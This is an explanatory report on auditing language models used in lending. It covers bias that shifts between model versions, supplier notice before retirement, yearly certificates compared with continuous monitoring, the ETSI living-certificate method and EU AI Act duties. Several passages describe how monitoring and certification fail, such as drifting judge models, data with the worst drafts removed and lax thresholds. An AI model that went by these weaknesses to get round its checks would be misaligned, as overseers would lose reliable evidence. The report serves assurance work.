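The cause of the change is also unknown. OpenAI may have altered how it served GPT-4.1 or replaced the model behind the name. Facchini did not record in 2025 which model the server reported, so the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 comes from the program that made the calls. Facchini also developed the theory and most of the hypotheses after collecting the first two rounds of data, so the results are less convincing than a test of predictions made in advance.

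### When a successor takes over

The lender would face a larger change when its supplier retires a model. Facchini compared each of the four original models with the one its supplier offered a year later, and added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The table gives the premium for an elite university.

| Supplier | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.47 (GPT-4.1) | 0.34 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0.17 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
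| Google | 0.42 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 0.41 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 0.61 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 (V3.1) | 0.77 (V4 Pro) | 0.84 (V4 Pro) |
| Mistral | 0.23 (Large 2411) | 0.51 (Large 2512) | 0.57 (Large 2512) |
| Anthropic | Not tested | 0.71 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 0.88 (Claude Fable 5.1) |

Every model favoured founders from elite universities in every run. In October, the premium appeared in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini concludes that language models as a class have this bias, but that each piece of evidence for it applies only to one model on one date. An investor might defend the premium as a reasonable response to a good education, and Facchini does not call it unfair. The study required a large effect that could be tracked over time.

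DeepSeek's successor shows how a fixed measure can miss a change in bias. The original model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than others and, among the founders it funded, gave them about €30,000 more. The successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but funded them 33 percentage points more often. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds. The lender would make the same mistake if it compared the loan sizes of accepted men and women but not their acceptance rates.

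Whether a certificate stays true also depends on the scale it uses. Mistral's premium more than doubled in Cohen's d, but the average gap in euros fell from about €24,000 to €20,000. The new model's amounts varied much less, so a slightly smaller gap was larger relative to the standard deviation. A certificate that set a limit on Cohen's d could stop being true while one that set a limit in euros remained true.

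Joint tests showed differences between the original and the successor for all four suppliers, but only OpenAI's two models ran on the same day. For OpenAI, the difference in the elite premium was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although the overall pattern of effects clearly differed. For the other three suppliers, the runs were a year apart, so other changes in how the supplier served its models may also have contributed.

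In the five-week repeats, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Large 2512 showed no significant change after correction. GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, but it had also risen from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second, so the model may simply be erratic. Claude Fable 5.1 had the clearest change, from 0.71 to 0.88, which remained significant under the strict test (p = 0.009 after correction). With only one repeat, Facchini could not tell whether this change was lasting or just noise.

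Facchini recommends that auditors test classes of models instead of single models, that suppliers state in every response which version produced it, and that a model change trigger a new audit. Testing classes would help a lender decide what to look for, but the premium ranged from 0.17 to 0.88, so a class-wide result could not support a numerical limit for one model. The other two measures would have caught Google's replacement of Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they would probably have missed the change in Claude Fable 5.1, because the server reported the same model name both times.

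### How much notice customers get

A customer needs time to repeat an audit before a supplier retires a model. In October 2026, Facchini examined the public documents and contract terms of the five suppliers and Together AI. For models in general release, the promised notice before retirement ranged from none to six months.

| Company | Notice it promises | Notice it gave for an audited model |
|---|---|---|
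| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months (GPT-4.1) |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months (Large 2411) |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Unclear (DeepSeek V3.1) |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised in the two cases where Facchini could compare promise and practice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for doing so in this case. None of the standard contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same or that the company would tell customers about changes to it. The companies made their promises about notice in online documentation, which they can edit at any time. Large customers may negotiate better terms in private contracts, which the study did not cover. One person classified the 43 passages with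 help from a language model, so no second reader could catch mistakes.

The companies' promises mostly cover the retirement of models, and smaller changes can come without an announced date. Four of the companies offer fixed model names, but only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind such a name will stay the same, and that promise doesn't cover routing, safety filters or default settings. OpenAI warns in its documentation that it changes its server configuration a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Google redirected requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to its successor on 8 October 2026 and announced this in a changelog. The old name continued to work, so a lender that did not read the changelog could have kept citing an audit of a model it was no longer using.

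A yearly audit can therefore remain valid after the model it describes has been shut down. Under a rule like New York's, an audit of GPT-4.1 from 14 September 2026 would be valid until September 2027. A month after the audit date, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down on 14 January 2027, eight months before the audit would expire.

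## How do certificates compare with continuous monitoring?

Unlike a yearly certificate, monitoring follows the model that people are using, but usually only the lender sees the results. Conventional audits take place every six to twelve months, according to *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a page by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. The lender can check its language model hourly, weekly and monthly. The table compares this monitoring with a certificate that an outside assessor issues after testing the same system.

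| | Yearly certificate | Bank-style monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The system's performance on the assessor's test cases | Inputs, outputs and errors in daily use |
| How often | Once a year | Hourly to monthly, with slower back-tests |
| Who does it | An outside assessor | The lender's staff, with review by its validators |
| Who pays | Usually the organisation under assessment | The lender |
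| Who can see the result | Anyone the holder shows it to, though often only in summary | The lender, its internal auditors and its supervisor |
| Who can stop the model | Nobody directly; the assessor can withdraw the certificate, which matters if a law or customer requires one | The lender's risk staff or the model's owner |
| How it fails | It goes out of date without any visible sign, or its criteria miss the harm | Managers ignore alarms or raise limits, or staff grade generously |

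### The best case for each

A certificate is most useful before the lender has any experience with a model. Suppose the lender is choosing between language models from two suppliers. It has no drafts from either model to monitor yet. But if one assessor ran both models on the same 1,000 loan files and found serious errors in 2% of one model's drafts and 5% of the other's, the lender could compare the models directly. Monitoring results from other lenders would be a poor substitute, because each lender decides for itself what counts as a serious error.

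Customers can also share the cost of a certificate. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a basic outside audit of a leading AI company would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and the most demanding kind several million dollars a year. Few lenders could pay for such an audit alone, but a $500,000 audit split among a supplier's 10,000 business customers would cost each of them $50.

A shared certificate is weaker evidence about any one customer's use. In Facchini's October run, each model's premium for an elite university varied across the six pitches. The largest was 1.6 times the smallest for Claude Fable 5.1 and 2.7 times for Mistral Large 2512. The pitches always ran in the same order, so changes during the run may explain part of the variation. Even so, a supplier's result on one kind of document is a poor guide to the exact error rate on another.

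Monitoring is better than a certificate when the details of use matter. The lender tests the whole system, with its own instructions, policy manual and applicants. It can discover within weeks that drafts for one group of applicants have become worse, and act without waiting for an assessor. But the people who count the errors work for the lender, which a high count would embarrass. Independent validators reduce this conflict of interest inside the lender, but an outsider, such as an investor who buys the lender's loans, can't tell whether the validators are doing their job.

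### A certificate that depends on monitoring

A European standards body has specified a way to join the two. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), also known by its number TS 104 008, came out in January 2026. It is the first specification for tracking legal requirements for AI systems continuously and automatically, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. The institute played a key role in drafting it. The method works like this:

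1. The organisation lists the requirements that its system must meet, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies.
2. It turns them into measurements. The lender might start from the risk that an officer relies on an overstated income, and set a limit of 6% on drafts with serious errors. The measurement plan records each metric, its threshold, the method and the frequency.
3. The people who will rely on the results review and approve the plan. They repeat this only after a significant change to the system, its data or the requirements.
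4. Software collects evidence, compares it with the thresholds and reports whether the system conforms. It does this on a schedule, whenever the organisation deploys a new model, and after warnings such as data drift.
5. The organisation either records the result itself or gives an outside assessor access to it. A certification body can go further and let its own software renew or revoke a "living certificate" as the evidence comes in.

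ETSI makes the organisation liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body liable for applying the decision rules correctly and impartially. But the certification body could apply the rules correctly to data from which the lender had dropped its worst drafts. The Basel rule for trading models, which counts a day without figures as an exception, would help against missing data but not against data that someone had selected, so the certification body should draw the sample of drafts itself.

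The organisation under assessment writes the measurement plan, and an outside assessor, if there is one, has to verify or accept it. Letting the lender write the plan makes some sense, because it knows best where its drafts can do harm. But the lender can also choose an easy test, so the rigour of the test depends largely on how hard the assessor argues about metrics and thresholds.

One of the specification's worked examples shows how a poor choice could be accepted. A fictional company forecasts sales for an online shop and checks the population stability index (PSI) every day against a limit of 0.20. The index stays above the limit for three days and reaches 0.27. The system's status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model on recent data. This rule would ensure that somebody responds. But the index does not measure forecasting errors,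 and the plan specifies retraining before anyone has found the cause, which could be a broken data feed.

The specification also calls for a high degree of automation. Automation works for one-token tests and comparisons of inputs, but the lender's best measure of errors is a sample of drafts that officers grade by hand. A judge model could replace the officers, but its own error rates can change. ETSI partly addresses this by requiring organisations to describe the uncertainty of their measurements, including any that comes from AI in the testing tools.

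A lender that buys a model could have its software query the supplier's conformity status and treat a failure there as a failure of its own system. This would give the lender early warning of problems it can't see itself, provided the supplier offers such a connection. The lender would still know little about how the supplier reached its status, because under the specification assessors receive test protocols, results and logs, while an organisation that only operates a system receives dashboards and alerts. The lender would need a contract to get the protocols.

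### Checking each claim as often as it can change

The frontier AI auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues, also from January 2026, concerns the safety and security of leading AI companies rather than the accuracy of loan assessments, but its timetable would suit both. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as governance and safety culture, once or twice a year. A training run, a release or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as a model's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it.

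Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers reach the model. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone had reviewed it. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must apply to amend its approval when changes mean it no longer meets the requirements. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker showing each company's auditor and latest conclusions, which would help because a downgrade protects only customers who hear about it.

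Deciding which changes are material is difficult. According to Facchini, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights. A certificate that listed only the weights would have stayed in force, while one that also listed the safety settings would have needed a review. The new filter might make no difference to loan assessments, or it might block every file that mentions a criminal record.

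A strict rule would also make certificates unreliable. The model behind the name "deepseek-chat" changed about six times a year. If each change led to a month-long review, the certificate would be under review for half the year, and customers would probably ignore its status. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and acknowledge no consensus on what should trigger a new certification. One workable rule would be to rerun a short test after every change and do a full review only if the results differ by more than an agreed amount.

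Facchini would also treat a retirement notice, a redirect to another model or a changed model fingerprint as a reason to audit again. Deployers should keep the exact prompts and scoring rules from each audit, because otherwise they can't tell a change in the model from a change in the test.

The case for living certificates rests mainly on argument, because there is little practical evidence on how well such arrangements work. Both worked examples in the ETSI specification use invented companies and results. Brundage and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure hardware and the PySyft software so that each side could protect its secrets during an evaluation. These tests involved only small systems that were not in public use, and they addressed an auditor's access to a model, not the renewal or withdrawal of certificates.

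### What Article 72 adds

European law will require providers of credit-scoring systems to monitor them, but not to obtain an outside certificate. *Article 72* of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them according to a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation that authorities use to assess compliance. According to a compliance guide by Standard Intelligence, providers must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. Monitoring must be proportionate to the system's risks. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems, which would matter to the lender if its language model extracted the incomes that the scoring model uses.

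If the lender made loans in the EU, it would probably have this duty for both its systems, even though the supplier controls the language model. Facchini points out that the Act appears to set no notice period for changes to a model inside someone else's high-risk system. An update that nobody told the lender about could therefore put it in breach.

The July 2026 amendments to the Act give the lender some help. The revised Article 25, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. The lender could reasonably argue that this includes notice of model changes, though the article does not mention notice. When a customer turns a supplier's AI system into a high-risk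 one, the supplier must normally hand over documentation and help with testing, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should use its system that way.

Article 72 is stronger than the US guidance on model risk because it is law, but it gives outsiders less assurance than a certificate because the provider monitors itself. The ETSI method could supply the evidence, but the Act does not require anyone to use it.

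### Does a continuous check still need a dated one?

Shea Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, argues that monitoring can't replace audits because somebody has to audit the monitoring. The ETSI method itself starts with people approving a measurement plan on a particular day. The automated loop is software that applies this plan and can't establish whether the plan was any good. If the loop uses a judge model, someone has to show that the judge works, and a second unverified model can't do that. Brown concludes that the chain of checks must end with a qualified, independent person who examines the evidence at a particular time, because otherwise the monitoring system's confident reports have no warrant.

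Brown founded and runs BABL AI, which sells independent audits of AI systems, so the conclusion favours the company's business. The argument still has merit. For example, the tests that limit false alarms over a monitor's whole lifetime depend on a fixed reference sample, and someone had to decide on a particular day that this sample represented normal conditions. Vadlamani and colleagues, who aren't selling such a product in their paper, also ask "who audits the auditor?" when one AI model checks another. They treat auditing as a statistical problem and estimate the risk that a system violates a stated constraint. The lender can use statistics to measure how uncertain its error rate is, but not to find out whether its definition of a serious error leaves out something important.

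In a letter that Brown quotes, the Australian regulator APRA criticised financial firms for relying on point-in-time and sample-based methods, which it called "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few of the firms had continuous monitoring that could detect problems promptly. Brown accepts APRA's criticism for audits of the AI system, but argues that the monitoring apparatus changes less and so needs a full review less often.

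That is only partly true. The lender's definition of a serious error may stay the same for years, but an update to the language model can change the judge model's accuracy, as in the earlier example where the share of errors it caught fell from 80% to 50%. A reviewer who measured 80% in January would have left the lender with a figure that was wrong by spring, which is the problem APRA described. The lender therefore has to include some checks of the monitor in the continuous monitoring, such as a fresh sample of human grades every month and drafts with planted errors. The dated review can then concentrate on what the monitoring can't check, such as whether the limits make sense and whether the graders have a stake in the result.

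APRA's criticism also goes too far if it covers every use of samples, because the problem is failing to renew them. Officers who grade a new random sample of 400 drafts each month can follow changes in the error rate.

Brown also cites APRA's finding that many internal audit teams lack the skills to assess AI, and argues that a firm that can't evaluate a system once can't design a monitor for it either. This is a good reason to get help with the design, but the lender also has to train or hire people who can run the monitor after an outside reviewer leaves. The lender's own validators can review the plan if only the lender relies on the results. An outside reviewer is needed much more when the lender makes claims to investors, customers or a regulator.

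### Twelve months with the lender's language model

An example with illustrative figures shows how much the choice can matter. The lender produces 20,000 drafts a year at an even rate. At first, 4% contain serious errors, against a limit of 6%. At the start of month four, the supplier replaces the model without notice, and the serious-error rate rises to 8%. At the start of month eight, the lender begins to serve people who have recently moved to the country and have payslips in foreign currencies. They make up 15% of applicants from then on, and both versions of the model make serious errors in 20% of drafts for these applicants.

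| Month | Yearly certificate | Monitoring alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assessor finds about 40 errors in 1,000 drafts and issues the certificate | Officers find about 16 errors in 400 drafts | The assessor also approves the measurement plan |
| 4 (supplier update) | Reveals nothing | A one-token test shows a change within about a day; officers then find about 32 errors in 400 drafts | The same tests also put the certificate under review |
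| 7 (before the launch) | Reveals nothing | Reveals nothing unless the lender chooses to test the new files | A required test finds about 12 errors in 60 trial drafts |
| 8 (new customer group) | Reveals nothing | Officers find about 12 errors in 60 drafts for the new group | Officers already write these assessments themselves |
| 12 | The assessor finds about 98 errors in 1,000 drafts and refuses to renew | Officers find about 16 errors in 400 drafts | The assessor renews the certificate for the original customers only |
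| Extra drafts with serious errors | 750 | 107 | 67 |

If the lender relies only on the certificate, nobody measures the model's error rate again until the end of the year. By then it is 0.85 × 8% + 0.15 × 20% = 9.8%. The lender has had 1,550 bad drafts over the year, 750 more than the 800 it would have had at the original 4%. The assessor can find the new group's problem by sorting the errors by customer. Working out when the supplier updated the model is harder, and if the supplier has retired the old version, the assessor can't run the two versions side by side.

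With monitoring alone, the lender learns about the update almost at once if the supplier's interface allows one-token tests. The officers' monthly sample then shows that the drafts have become worse, and it has a 92% chance of exceeding the limit of 24 errors in 400. The lender returns to the old version at the end of the month, after 67 extra bad drafts.

The new customer group is harder to notice in the overall figures. With the old version back in use, the group raises the overall error rate only to 6.4%, so a month's sample would exceed the limit a little more than half the time. Sorting the same sample by customer group makes the problem obvious. An error rate of 4% would produce seven or more errors in 60 drafts only 1% of the time, while a rate of 20% would do so 97% of the time. Officers write the new group's assessments themselves from month nine, after the group has added another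 40 bad drafts.

This monitoring would probably pay for itself. If officers catch half of all bad drafts and each one they miss does $1,400 of harm, as in the earlier example, the extra errors cost about $525,000 with the certificate alone and $75,000 with monitoring. Grading 4,800 drafts a year at $15 each costs $72,000. The time officers spend on the new group's assessments would reduce the saving somewhat.

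The combination prevents the last 40 bad drafts because the lender has to report the new customer group and test it before launch. A lender with good model risk management would do this anyway, so the certificate helps here only if the lender would otherwise have skipped the test. Its larger benefit is to people outside the lender. An investor who relied on the yearly certificate would learn of the update's effects at the end of the year, and one who relied on the lender's private monitoring might never learn of them. With a living certificate, the investor would see in month four that something was under review.

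That visibility matters most when the lender's managers ignore the alarms. Monitoring alone would then prevent none of the 750 extra bad drafts. Combining monitoring with a certificate would not force the managers to act either, but they would lose the certificate and have to explain the loss to anyone who required one.

Automatic revocation needs some protection against chance. A model with a steady error rate of 4% would exceed the limit in about 2% of monthly samples, so it would wrongly lose its certificate in about one year in five. Requiring a second sample of 400 to confirm the first would cut this to about one year in 200, and the rule would still catch an error rate of 8% about 85% of the time in any month.

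The result also depends on the limit in the measurement plan. If the lender had proposed 12% instead of 6% and the assessor had accepted it, the certificate would almost certainly have stayed in force all year, even if nobody had corrected either problem. The software would have applied the 12% limit correctly every month, so only a person reviewing the plan could have objected to it.
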